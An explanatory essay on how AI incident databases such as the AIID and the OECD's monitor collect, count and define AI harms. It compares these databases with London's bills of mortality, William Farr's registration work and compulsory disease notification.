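# What Routine Incident Statistics Can and Cannot Do for Governing AI Harms

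## AI incident counts and where they come from

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system is involved in harm. Examples include a robotaxi hitting a cyclist, a lawyer filing a brief that cites cases a chatbot invented, and a fraudster cloning a daughter's voice to demand a ransom from her mother. Most countries do not require anyone to report such events, so the public record consists mainly of a few databases that volunteers, researchers and software compile from news stories. Journalists and officials quote the yearly totals as evidence of how dangerous AI has become.

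One widely quoted count comes from the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists 233 AIID incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The annual count had stayed under 100 until 2022.

A technology minister who has only those two totals cannot tell why the count rose by 55 per cent. AI systems may have become more harmful per use, people may be using them more, or reporters may have become more interested. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) make this their main criticism of raw counts, which combine people's readiness to report, the scale of use and the frequency of harm per use. The minister needs to know the cause because the right response could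 be tighter safety rules if harm per use has risen, but perhaps nothing at all if only reporters' interest has grown.

For 2025, people sent the AIID public accounts of at least 362 separate events in which AI allegedly caused harm or nearly did, and the editors judged those accounts good enough to record. The editors do not investigate the claims. How far 362 falls below the real number depends on how harms come to be reported and recorded.

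### From an event to a number

In June 2021, police in Maryland allegedly relied on a lead from facial recognition software when they wrongfully arrested and detained Kimberlee Williams. The case is now incident 1476 in the AIID. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists it among the new records for May to July 2026, almost five years after the arrest.

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a funnel with six filters. A harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise it as a failure of AI, a record has to survive and reach someone who will report it, and the database has to pick up the report and find it within scope. An arrest passes the first filter easily, but the second is harder because the person arrested cannot see that software suggested her name. Unless the police disclose this or a lawyer uncovers it, the event looks like an ordinary wrongful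 arrest. Arrests also leave paperwork, which many other harms do not. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

Losses at successive filters multiply. In a hypothetical case where half the harms reaching each of the six filters got through, one harm in 64 would reach the database. The filters also favour sudden, dramatic events with an articulate English-speaking victim over slow or diffuse harms.

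After a contributor submits an article, an editor reviews it using five questions from *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026): whether there is a specific event, whether the editor can identify an AI system, whether that system helped cause the harm, whether there is real harm or a credible near miss beyond ordinary inconvenience, and whether the evidence is adequate. To answer the third question, the editor considers whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Other collections use different criteria, which partly explains why their totals differ.

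The editor also decides whether the article describes a new event or one already on file. A second newspaper story, a lawsuit or a regulator's letter about the same event goes into the existing record and does not raise the count. The editor then dates the record by when the event happened, where the sources allow. The Williams arrest therefore counts once, in the total for 2021 rather than 2026.

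The last step is classification. Atherton's roundup puts the arrest in a group of eight new records about public-sector power, civil rights and automated decisions by institutions. The finished chart shows the arrest only as one more incident in a category.

A single incident can stand for very different amounts of harm. Incident 1477, in which scammers used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to get money out of one couple in Florida, counts the same as Incident 1585, in which Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton et al., 2024) discusses a harder case, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families, many of whom had children taken into foster care. An editor could file one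 incident or one for each family, and it is unclear on what date the harm began or whether it has ended.

### The main collections

Four collections come up repeatedly in policy work. The table gives the three for which a current size can be stated.

| Collection | Operator | Source of records | Classifier | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Responsible AI Collaborative | Submissions from the public, mostly news articles | Human editors | Incident numbers up to 1828 in mid-November 2026 |
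| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) | OECD | Automated news feed in many languages | Language models | About 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026 |
| AI Incident Tracker | MIT AI Risk Repository, with Arcola AI | The AIID's reports | Language model | The AIID's records, reclassified |

The fourth is the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository, which Paeth and colleagues describe as an index of similar public reports that uses different methods. As its name suggests, it covers controversies as well as incidents and automation as well as AI, so its total is unlikely to match the others.

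The AIID is a small operation given how heavily people rely on it. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it in 2026, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, or about 40 each. A few energetic people joining or leaving could visibly change the yearly total. McGregor (2026) wrote in *Funding the AIID* that the team had collected and annotated over 5,000 reports by hand, on what McGregor called a tight budget. (A report is a source document, and one incident may have several.) Stanford HAI believes the manual process produces better records but adds them more slowly and favours English-language media and high-profile events. The highest incident number only approximates the number of live records, since editors sometimes merge duplicates and retire a number.

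The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, designed its monitor, AIM, for broad coverage. OECD's *AI Incidents* explains that the project's first phase began in 2023 and used press reports because many incidents never become public in any other form. The organisation expects reported incidents to be a small subset of the total. Software collects clusters of articles about the same event from Event Registry, a news service. Language models then label each cluster as an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to an incident) or neither. AIM logged 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AIID's figure for the whole of 2025. In OECD data from mid-September 2026, AIM's combined total of incidents and hazards was about 17,629. By early December it had grown by some 1,900, an increase larger than the number of incidents the AIID has recorded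 in its entire existence.

A good part of that difference comes from what the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) includes. Of the 14,530 entries that Mengesha and colleagues found earlier in 2026, 5,312 were hazards, and a hazard can be only a warning. One entry for 2 December 2026 records that Elon Musk, in interviews and podcasts, warned that AI might wipe out humanity. AIM can also count the same story more than once. Its software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a story that returns to the news a month later with a court ruling may enter as a new event. Under the same December date, AIM lists Anthropic's use of pirated books to train its Claude models and the $1.5 billion settlement that followed, although both are older than the entry. Anyone quoting an AIM total should at least filter out the hazards.

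The MIT tracker takes all its incidents from the AIID. The company Arcola AI built and runs a language-model pipeline that sorts the AIID's reports by cause, type of risk, severity of harm and other categories. By this classification, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository, about half of the reported incidents were intentional, and the most common purpose of the systems involved was generating deepfake video. These figures are useful for understanding what people submit to the AIID, but they do not show that half of all harm from AI is deliberate, because a deepfake of a president is much easier to notice and to attribute to AI than a biased credit score.

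MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot test of how reliably incidents can be classified. Two people with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, and then eight language models did the same. The study measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The two humans reached only 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the risk tiers of the European Union's AI Act. On those tiers, four of the eight models scored below zero against the answers the humans had agreed on after discussion. With clearer instructions, the best model then matched the level of human agreement on every classification. That result probably overstates the model's reliability a little, since the team tuned the instructions on the same ten incidents. The team plans a larger study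 with some cases held back. The humans' 0.31 matters more for the minister, because a chart of "severe" AI incidents rests on a judgment that two informed people, reading the same reports, often make differently.

These collections are also not independent of each other. The tracker repeats the AIID's data, and the AIID and AIM both depend on news reports. Stanford HAI points out that both show a sharp rise in reported incidents. Either an increase in harm or an increase in news coverage of AI would produce this rise.

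### Why one year has several totals

Stanford HAI puts the AIID's 2025 total at 362 incidents. TechRound, a British business news site, puts it at 346, based on a review of the database by the news outlet Cybernews. The figures can both be correct, because the total for a past year changes as editors add older events. They probably come from copies of the database taken on different days.

Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 lists 148 newly added incidents and the dates they happened. At least 37 of them happened in 2025, and at least ten more between 2020 and 2024. Stanford HAI's incident data run only to the beginning of 2026, so its count of 362 for 2025 almost certainly leaves out those 37. Adding them gives 399, so three months of editing raised the 2025 total by about a tenth, before counting whatever the editors added in the months before and after. Both Stanford HAI and Our World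 in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which republishes the series, warn that the counts for past years change, but people tend to leave out this warning when they quote the number in speeches.

The number of records the editors create in a period is yet another quantity. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covers 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025. The next roundup (Atherton, 2026) covers 108 for November to January, and the one for May to July covers 148. Another 210 followed between the start of August and mid-November 2026. These counts measure the editors' work, which depends on events in the world but also on who had time to go through a backlog. Reports of a year's total should therefore always give both the year the events happened and the date of the count.

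### The terms needed to read a count

Answering the minister's question about danger requires a rate. That rate is the number of harmful events, such as the 362, divided by exposure, which is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred. One rough measure of exposure for ChatGPT is its number of weekly users, which Mengesha and colleagues put at 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million that December.

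The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the amount of use. Aviation is the standard example, and the AI Incident Database (AIID) uses it to explain why incident records are worth keeping. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and because the measure allows for the growth in flying, the fall is evidence that flying became safer. No comparable figure exists for AI as a whole. Dividing the AIID's total by the number of ChatGPT users would be meaningless, since the total also includes incidents involving robotaxis, facial recognition and faked adverts, which have nothing to do with how many people use ChatGPT. The monitor's home page reports that incidents have fallen as a percentage of all AI news, but this figure adjusts only for the volume of journalism about AI and doesn't measure use.

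The count also depends on the reporting probability, the share of actual incidents that end up in the record. Suppose 1,000 harmful events occur in each of two years. If 100 of them reach a database in the first year and 155 in the second, the count rises by 55 per cent, as the AIID's did, even though the number of harmful events stayed the same. Nobody knows the reporting probability for AI incidents in general, and it surely differs a great deal between, say, a fatal robotaxi crash and a chatbot's bad advice to a teenager.

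Incident counts depend heavily on how records are collected. Passive surveillance means waiting for reports. Most AIID contributors send in articles they happen to come across, according to the database's correspondence with Mengesha and colleagues. Active surveillance means searching for incidents. In 2026, after reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local press and worked backwards through earlier cases. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of a country's share of the world's AI harm. Countries where nobody has yet done a similar search may have many incidents that the database is missing.

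A survey, another active method, can give the minister the share of a defined group that has had incidents, which the AIID's total cannot. The AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey asked business leaders in several regions, excluding China, whether their organisations had experienced AI incidents. In both 2024 and 2025, 8 per cent said they had, while the AIID's total rose from 233 to 362. Among the affected organisations, however, the proportion with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent. The survey covers only businesses and relies on what their leaders know and will admit, so it cannot refute the AIID's data on scams or deepfakes.

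## What death counts and disease notification achieved

Governments relied on counts with an unknown reporting probability long before AI existed. London's parish clerks published weekly counts of the city's burials from December 1603 and added causes of death from 1629. These bills of mortality missed many deaths and listed others under the wrong cause. One reader still used them to estimate how many plague deaths the clerks had mislabelled and roughly how many people lived in London. Civil registration replaced the bills in the nineteenth century, and Parliament later required doctors to report certain diseases.

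### The weekly bill

Plague was the reason for the bills. Brett-James's *The London Bills of Mortality in the 17th Century* describes weekly returns from as early as 1527, but with long gaps in the returns between outbreaks. After the epidemic of 1603, the clerks kept compiling them. Death By Numbers, a research project on the bills, puts London's plague deaths between 1563 and 1665 at about 225,000.

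The London draper John Graunt described the weekly routine in *Natural and Political Observations* (1662, reprinted in Petty and Graunt, *The Economic Writings of Sir William Petty*). When someone died, the family had the church bell tolled or ordered a grave, and the sexton told the parish's searchers, who were elderly women sworn to the job. They viewed the body, asked questions and decided the cause of death. They reported it to the parish clerk, who took the week's burials and christenings to the hall of the Company of Parish Clerks on Tuesday night. The Company added up the returns, printed the bill of mortality on Wednesday and distributed it on Thursday to households that paid four shillings a year.

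A burial on a Monday could therefore be reported in print by Thursday, whereas the wrongful arrest of Kimberlee Williams did not appear in the AIID until almost five years later.

Bell, the Company's own clerk, defended the bills in *London's Remembrancer* (1665), saying they were meant to give general notice of plague and identify the infected places so that people could avoid them. Graunt wrote that most subscribers looked at the total at the foot of the sheet and picked out any strange deaths to talk about. In plague time, the rich also used the bill to judge whether to leave town, and tradesmen used it to guess how business would go. Arkeonews (2026) reports on McBride's study of how the diarist Samuel Pepys used the figures during the 1665 epidemic.

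City officials knew that the number could cause trouble. Brett-James describes a 1609 rule under which the Lord Mayor received the bill at eight on Thursday morning and nobody else could have it until ten. Anyone who leaked it before then faced a fine of ten shillings. Exaggerated reports of plague hurt London's trade, and the rule gave the mayor two hours' notice of the true figure.

The bills had large gaps. Boulton and Schwarz stress in *Yet Another Inquiry into the Trustworthiness of Eighteenth-Century London's Bills of Mortality* that the bills counted burials in Anglican parish churchyards rather than deaths. Jews, Catholics, Quakers and many Protestant dissenters had their own burial grounds. Families also moved bodies between parishes, so a parish with a popular new burial ground could appear to have become unhealthy. Some clerks didn't report. In 1781 the critic Black complained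 that the clerk of Bethnal Green had sent in no return for the previous year, and had reported only four burials for 1769, when the parish usually had several hundred a year. The Company had no power to compel him to report.

The area of London covered by the death counts also grew, from 1,853 acres in 1603 to 22,538 acres in 1636, according to Brett-James, after the addition of six suburban parishes. Anyone who compared the totals for those two years without allowing for this would have mistaken many deaths in the added area for a rise in mortality.

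### Graunt's correction of the plague toll

In the year to mid-December 1625, London's parishes buried 54,265 people. The searchers attributed 35,417 of the deaths to plague and the other 18,848 to everything else. Graunt thought the second figure far too high. By his reckoning the city buried between 7,000 and 8,000 people in an ordinary year, from all causes. That left about 11,000 deaths to explain, and the likeliest explanation was that they were plague deaths under other names. He moved them across:

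18,848 − about 7,500 = about 11,000 misplaced deaths

35,417 + about 11,000 = about 46,000 plague deaths

Graunt had a second reason for suspicion. Both 1603 and 1625 had roughly one christening for every eight burials, so the two years looked equally deadly. Yet plague made up about eight in ten of the recorded deaths in 1603 and only seven in ten in 1625. The correction raises the 1625 share to about 85 per cent, which he rounded to four in five.

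Graunt concluded that about a quarter more people died of plague than the bills showed, and he tried this on another epidemic. In 1636 the bills had about 10,400 plague deaths and 12,959 from other causes. Moving a quarter of 10,400, or 2,600, out of the second group left 10,359, which was in line with the years around it. (He was loose about the fraction. For 1625, 11,000 is about a quarter of the corrected toll but nearly a third of the recorded one.)

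The weak point in Graunt's calculation is his figure of 7,000 to 8,000 burials for an ordinary year, which can be checked against the weekly totals Bell printed. In the fourteen weeks to 24 March 1625, before the plague took hold, the parishes buried an average of 216 people a week, which would be about 11,200 over a year. Elsewhere in his book, Graunt himself puts the burials of 1624 at about 12,000. If 11,200 is the normal level, the excess falls to about 7,600 and the corrected plague toll falls to about 43,000. That is 79 per cent of all burials, so his conclusion about the two epidemics still holds and fits slightly better.

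Bell disagreed with this approach, arguing that other diseases also increased in plague years because the same bad air caused them. The timing gives Graunt some support. In the week to 28 July 1625, the bills show 3,583 burials, 2,471 of them from plague. The remaining 1,112 are about five times the winter level. By late November, when the plague was almost over, deaths from other causes had fallen back to about 200 a week. Bell was wrong about bad air, but he could still have been partly right that other deaths increased, since an epidemic leaves sick people without nurses and children without parents. However, Graunt thought that two-fifths of Londoners fled in the great plague years, which should have lowered ordinary deaths in the city and made the true excess larger. The exact toll cannot be determined, but it was clearly well above 35,417.

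Graunt could make this correction only because the clerks counted every burial, not just plague burials. He noted that a true account of the plague requires an account of the other diseases. The same requirement applies to AI incidents. A database that records only known incidents has no other category in which the missing ones, such as wrongful arrests where nobody disclosed the software's role, could show up as an excess.

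### What else the bills could support

The bills did not give ages at death, but Graunt wanted to know how many children died young. He added up the causes that he thought killed only small children, such as teething, rickets and convulsions, and got 71,124 deaths over twenty years. To these he added half of the 12,210 deaths from smallpox, measles and a few similar causes. He divided this total by the 229,250 deaths from all causes, less about 16,000 from plague, and found that about 36 per cent of children died before the age of six.

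Newton (2012), in *Parochial registration and the Bills of Mortality*, examined this kind of assumption using the few parish registers that give both age and cause. Some causes did apply mainly to children, but others fit the assumption less neatly. In Whitechapel in the 1740s, about one in seven of those who died of "convulsions" was over a year old, and some were adults. Graunt's 36 per cent therefore depends on guesses that were roughly right.

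There was no census, so he also had to estimate the population. From the number of births he inferred that about 24,000 women were having children. He assumed there were twice as many families as such women, with eight people in each, which gave about 384,000 people in London and its nearer suburbs. As a check, he reckoned that three people died each year in every eleven families, which implies about 13,000 burials a year, roughly what the bills show around 1660.

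During the plague of 1665, Graunt used the same sort of reasoning to forecast the peak in weekly burials. *London Plague Statistics in 1665* (Bellhouse, 1998) reconstructs his calculation. Graunt believed that the population had grown by a factor of 13/8 since 1625, when burials peaked at about 5,200 in a week. Multiplying the two gives 8,450. Graunt wrote 8,400, and the actual peak was 8,297.

Graunt was less fortunate with a series of weekly plague deaths supposedly from the 1590s. In it, deaths jumped from 118 to 927 in one week, and later fell to 258 and then rose to 852. He argued that such leaps must come from changes in the air, because contagion between people could not work so fast. Bellhouse shows that someone almost certainly made the series up, probably in 1636. For example, the final digits of successive weeks keep adding up to ten, and the weekly figures don't add up to the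 printed total. Even the 258 was probably a misprint for 958. Graunt had no obvious way to know this, since the numbers had circulated for decades on printed sheets with no indication of who had compiled them.

### The French pox and the searchers' reputation

Over the same twenty years, the bills attributed only 392 of the 229,250 deaths to the French pox, or syphilis. Graunt found this hard to believe, because a large share of men were said to have caught it at some time. He asked around and learned that all 392 came from the clerks of two parishes, St Giles's and St Martin's in the Fields, where the most miserable brothels were. Deaths in the specialist hospitals were recorded as ulcers and sores. He concluded that most of the rest were recorded as consumption, because the disease left the body so thin that the searchers could not tell the difference, and because they were bribed with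 ale and a double fee. Only "hated persons" and those whose noses the disease had eaten away were recorded as dying of the pox.

Graunt gave no corrected figure for the pox, and his method for the plague, which was to subtract a normal year's deaths from an unusual year's, could not have produced one. The plague deaths stood out because they all occurred in one summer. Families hid the pox every year at about the same rate, so the hidden deaths were already included in what looked like the normal level of consumption. The same method will also miss any AI harm that companies or victims conceal at a steady rate, for instance through confidential settlements.

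Later writers generalized Graunt's remark about the ale to all the searchers. One historian in 1927 called them "old hags" whom no respectable woman would have joined. *Reckoning with London* (1996) argues that scholars blamed the women when they could not get the statistics they wanted from the bills, which the clerks had designed to track the weekly rise and fall of epidemics.

Bellhouse defends the searchers by comparing the bills with the surviving burial registers of 26 London parishes. Apart from one outlier in each year (the one in 1625 was apparently a copying error), the correlation was 0.99 for both 1603 and 1625. This supports the bills' totals but is little evidence that their causes of death were accurate, because most registers left causes out.

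Bellhouse finds that the large undercount of plague began in each epidemic once recorded plague deaths reached about 400 a week. He suggests that the searchers had more bodies than they could examine properly. This is plausible, but pressure from households also grew with the epidemic. When the searchers reported plague, officials shut the whole family inside the house, so every household had a strong reason to pay the searchers to report another cause. A parish clerk could also lower the count. In August 1665 one told Pepys that nine people had died of plague in the parish that week and that he had reported six.

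*Bills of Mortality* (2020), an essay in *The Lancet*, judges the searchers accurate enough for the bills' purposes, and this seems fair. A Londoner deciding whether to leave needed to know if plague was rising and in which parishes. An undercount of a quarter would rarely have changed that decision. The bills are a poor guide to slower diseases. Newton finds that rickets almost vanished from them during the eighteenth century, although skeletons from London burials show the disease remained common.

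### Civil registration and William Farr

England and Wales began civil registration in July 1837, under an Act of 1836. Local registrars recorded each death with the person's name, age, sex, occupation and cause of death. Because the registrars were officials of the state rather than the church, their records included the dissenters whom the bills had left out. The census, held every ten years since 1801, supplied the population of each district, so the new General Register Office could publish death rates, whereas the parish clerks had published only counts of deaths.

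William Farr, a doctor who joined the office in 1839, ran its statistical work for four decades. He found that doctors used three or four names for the same disease, and sometimes one name for several diseases. Farr thought a standard set of names mattered as much to this work as weights and measures did to physics. He grouped the causes of death, putting epidemic and contagious diseases first, sorting most other diseases by the part of the body they affected, and giving violent deaths a group of their own. The office sent lists of preferred terms to registrars and doctors, and later international classifications kept much of his grouping.

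Farr believed that the epidemic diseases were largely preventable. He grouped them under one heading so that he could show that one town lost far more people to them than another of similar size. This gave local reformers a figure to present to their council.

Farr's study of the cholera epidemic of 1848–49, published in 1852, shows what could be learned from such data. Cholera had killed about 14,000 people in London, and Farr found that the death rate across districts fell steadily with height above the Thames. In districts less than 20 feet above the river's high-water mark, 102 people in every 10,000 had died. Between 20 and 40 feet the figure was 65, and between 40 and 60 feet it was 34.

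He even found a formula. If the death rate at height *e* is *m*, then the rate at another height *e′* is approximately

*m* × (*e* + 13) / (*e′* + 13)

with heights in feet. Starting from 102 deaths per 10,000 at an average height of 10 feet, this gives about 37 at 50 feet and 23 at 90 feet. The recorded rates were 34 and 22. Farr took the close fit as support for the leading theory of the time, that cholera came from poisonous vapours, which would be thickest near the river.

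The deaths and their pattern were real, but the theory was wrong. Cholera spreads mainly through contaminated water, and many low-lying districts got their water from the dirtiest stretch of the Thames. Because height and water supply were correlated, a table of deaths by height could not separate their effects.

The physician John Snow compared neighbours in south London who lived at the same elevation but drank different water. The Southwark and Vauxhall company and its rival, Lambeth, had laid pipes along the same streets, but Lambeth had moved its intake upstream of London's sewage in 1852. In the first seven weeks of the 1854 epidemic, Snow counted 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses among Southwark and Vauxhall's customers and 37 among Lambeth's. He took the addresses of the dead from Farr's office, and Farr had the registrars start recording which company supplied each house. During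 the 1866 epidemic, Farr himself used death returns to trace an outbreak in east London to a water company.

The register was essential to finding the cause of cholera, but finding it also took an additional fact about each death and a good choice of comparison. Someone who finds that AI incidents cluster in a particular country or type of product is in about the same position as Farr in 1852.

### Compulsory notification

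During an epidemic, authorities who rely on a death register learn of a case only after the patient has died. In the 1870s and 1880s, several British towns obtained local powers to require reports of living cases. Parliament generalised the idea in the Infectious Disease (Notification) Act 1889, which created a national list of notifiable diseases, those that doctors must by law report to a health authority.

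The listed diseases were smallpox, cholera, diphtheria, membranous croup, erysipelas, scarlet fever, and typhus, typhoid, enteric, relapsing, continued and puerperal fevers. Some were overlapping names for the same illness, presumably so that a doctor could not avoid reporting a case by using a different name. A local authority could add other diseases with central government approval.

A doctor who diagnosed a listed disease had to send a certificate with the patient's name and address to the district's medical officer of health. The authority paid the doctor two shillings and sixpence for each private patient and one shilling for each patient seen as part of a public post. Failure to report could bring a fine of up to forty shillings. The head of the household also had to report, which covered at least some families who never called a doctor.

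The Act applied at once in London. Elsewhere, each local authority could choose whether to adopt it until an 1899 Act made it compulsory everywhere. National totals for the 1890s therefore reflect the number of districts taking part as well as the amount of disease.

The address on the certificate mattered more than the total number of cases. With it, the medical officer could visit the house, arrange for the patient to go to an isolation hospital, have the rooms disinfected and look for a common source such as a dairy. None of this required a complete count. If doctors reported only half the typhoid cases from a contaminated milk round, the officer could still trace them to the milk. But missing cases were a serious problem for comparing years or towns, and the fee and the fine only partly solved it.

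### Harms that are not on the list

A list of notifiable diseases works only for diseases that somebody has already described. AIDS was not on any list in 1981, and doctors could not have reported it by name because it had not yet been named.

The first published account appeared on 5 June 1981 in the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*, a bulletin of the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC). Doctors in Los Angeles described five young gay men with a rare lung infection, *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. In the United States this infection had almost always occurred in people whose immune systems were badly damaged, for example by cancer treatment. These five had been healthy, and two had died. Five cases in a city of millions would not have noticeably changed any general statistic on pneumonia, but they were alarming because there was no known reason for these men to have the infection.

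At about the same time, the CDC got a hint from requests for pentamidine, a drug for this pneumonia. The drug had no commercial licence and the CDC was its only American supplier, so doctors had to ask the agency for it and describe the patient. In the spring of 1981, Sandra Ford, a technician who handled the requests, noticed that they were becoming more frequent and that some were for young men with no known cause of immune damage. She told her superiors. The drug service had a nearly complete record of an event that was normally very rare, although nobody had set it up to detect new diseases.

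In July the CDC published a report on 26 gay men with Kaposi's sarcoma, an unusual cancer, and began actively searching for more cases. It published a case definition in September 1982, and only then could routine reporting begin to show the size of the epidemic. The definition changed several times afterwards, with large effects on the count. Routine notification was valuable for tracking AIDS once people knew what to look for, but alert doctors and an odd administrative record had to reveal the disease first.

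International rules had the same weakness for longer. The International Health Regulations of 1969, a binding agreement among members of the World Health Organization (WHO), covered six diseases at first and only cholera, plague and yellow fever by 1981. When a new and often fatal pneumonia, later called SARS, appeared in southern China in November 2002, the Regulations did not oblige China to report it. WHO received an official report in February 2003. The disease killed more than 700 people in several countries.

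WHO's members adopted new Regulations in May 2005, and these came into force in June 2007. A government must now assess unusual health events of any kind, including chemical and radiological ones, by asking four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

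If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. The rules also keep a short list of diseases for which a single case always requires notification: smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus and any new type of human influenza.

However, the questions call for judgment, and the government answering them may have the most to lose from the answer. The fourth question in effect makes the potential expense of reporting a reason to report. The 2005 Regulations therefore also allow WHO to act on information from other sources and to ask the government to confirm it. This was useful on 31 December 2019, when WHO's office in China found a notice about cases of pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission.

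For AI, a fixed list would suit familiar harms, such as driverless car crashes. A rule based on criteria would better suit failures that nobody has described yet, although companies will disagree about what counts as unexpected. The Regulations combine the two, and there is no obvious reason an AI reporting law could not do the same.

### What made these systems useful, and what AI records have

The oldest of these systems relied on untrained observers and bad theories of disease, but it was still useful, largely because it kept to a schedule. Londoners could compare each Thursday's bill with the previous week's. AI incident records also keep up reasonably well, since the OECD's AIM adds entries continually and the AIID's editors publish regular roundups. The parish clerks had far less trouble with late entries, though, because people were usually buried soon after they died.

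Burial also explains why their totals were nearly complete, at least for Anglicans in the seventeenth century. A family could bribe a searcher to change the cause of death, but it still had to bury the body. AI incidents have no equivalent of burial, so the databases' totals are far from complete. The nearest substitute is probably to add a question about AI to records that already exist and are fairly complete, such as police reports of serious road crashes or coroners' records. A government could then estimate AI's share of a known total, and would at least see any unexplained rise in the rest.

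Farr could calculate death rates because he had census counts of the population in each district. AI as a whole has no such denominator, but usable figures exist in a few areas, such as miles driven by robotaxis, and companies hold detailed records of how much their chatbots are used.

The last condition is an authority that can act on what it learns. A medical officer who received a notification could visit the house that day. The nonprofit that runs the AIID can correct its records and warn the public, but neither it nor the OECD can inspect a company or take a product off the market. Regulators in some countries and industries have such powers, and the public databases may give them leads, but regulators cannot count on these leads because nobody has to send the AIID anything. Its editors cannot compel a witness to report, just as the Parish Clerks' Company could not compel the clerk of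 Bethnal Green.

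## Defining an incident so that counts stay comparable

Before people can count AI incidents, they need a case definition, which is a written rule for deciding whether an event qualifies as one. Two databases with different case definitions will have different totals for the same events. If a database's definition changes, its count can rise even when harm has not.

McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, slides for a workshop at the US standards agency NIST, recalls the search in 2018 for a word to describe what the AIID, then still a spreadsheet, would collect. "Accidents" and "failures" left out deliberate harm, "vulnerabilities" were not events, and "crashes" was too specific. "Incidents" was broad enough, but it left most of the question of what to include open. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no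 agreed definition of the term as of July 2025.

### Three definitions and one hospital

The table compares three working definitions. The AIID's comes from the guide by Atherton and McGregor, and the OECD's comes from *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024). For AIAAIC, the table combines the repository's statement of scope with the definition quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

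| | AIID | OECD | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual or possible harm | Harm and near harm | Harm only; near misses and other possible harms are "hazards" | Harm and potential harm |
| Alleged or established harm | A public allegation is enough | The wording requires harm, but the monitor relies on news that the OECD does not verify | The event must be public; no standard of proof |
| Role of AI | Without the AI system, the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way | An AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to the harm, directly or indirectly | AI, algorithms or automation drove the event or relate to it |
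| Which harms qualify | Harm to people, property or the environment, beyond ordinary inconvenience | Harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment | Disruption, loss, emergency or crisis |

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to suggest insulin doses, and it suggests ten times the right amount. A nurse who happens to be passing by notices the error and stops the injection. The local newspaper reports it.

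The AIID counts this event as an incident because its editors include a near harm when something independent of the system prevented the injury. The OECD's definition makes it a hazard, so it doesn't add to the OECD's incident total. AIAAIC would probably count it as an incident, although an editor could question whether an injection that never happened is an emergency.

Small changes to the story would change how the three classify it. If the system's own dose limit had blocked the order, the AIID would usually leave the event out because a built-in safeguard had worked, but the OECD could still call it a hazard. If the nurse had come too late and the patient had fallen ill, all three would count it. If the wrong dose had come from a fixed formula in a spreadsheet, probably only AIAAIC would count it, because it also covers ordinary automation.

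The definitions also differ on harm that occurs while a company is building a system. Perset and Aranda note that training a model on proprietary information could infringe copyright before anyone uses the model, so the settlement over Anthropic's pirated books fits the OECD's definition. Atherton and McGregor tell AIID editors not to record an event merely because someone collected data for AI training. On a plain reading, that instruction excludes the pirated books from the AIID.

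The line between actual and possible harm is often hard to apply, even though it looks the easiest. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, classified 100 early incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID). According to the database, 41 involved harm, 15 were near misses, and the other 44 were unclear.

The total depends heavily on whether an incident must involve actual harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 public records of problems with AI agents, which are systems that take actions through software tools. Only 184 of them involved harm to a real party, including five of the 285 that came from security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations. If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the total would jump with hardly any change in harm. A statistic that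 includes near misses and demonstrations should therefore report them separately.

### One fault, 10,000 patients

Suppose a dosing system used at hundreds of hospitals has a fault that gives 10,000 patients too much insulin. An engineer would count one problem, since one repair fixes it, while a doctor would count 10,000 patients. Epidemiologists dealing with contaminated food count both outbreaks and cases.

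The AIID originally distinguished only reports and incidents. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, added the variant, a further incident with the same system, the same causes and similar harm. Under this scheme, a fault that caused similar harm 10,000 times would be one incident with 9,999 variants. McGregor and colleagues made the change mainly because editors could not process every repetition by hand. They also proposed numbering variants within each incident, so that AIID:2000.37 would be variant 37 of incident 2000.

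Editors still have considerable discretion. Atherton and McGregor let them create a new incident instead of a variant when merging would hide differences in actors, places or official responses. The October 2026 version of their guide also allows one record for a whole disinformation campaign and another for a notable event within it. Sometimes editors have to record several events as one incident because the sources lump them together. Paeth and colleagues give the example of incident 711, a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents that the reporting gives no way to tell apart.

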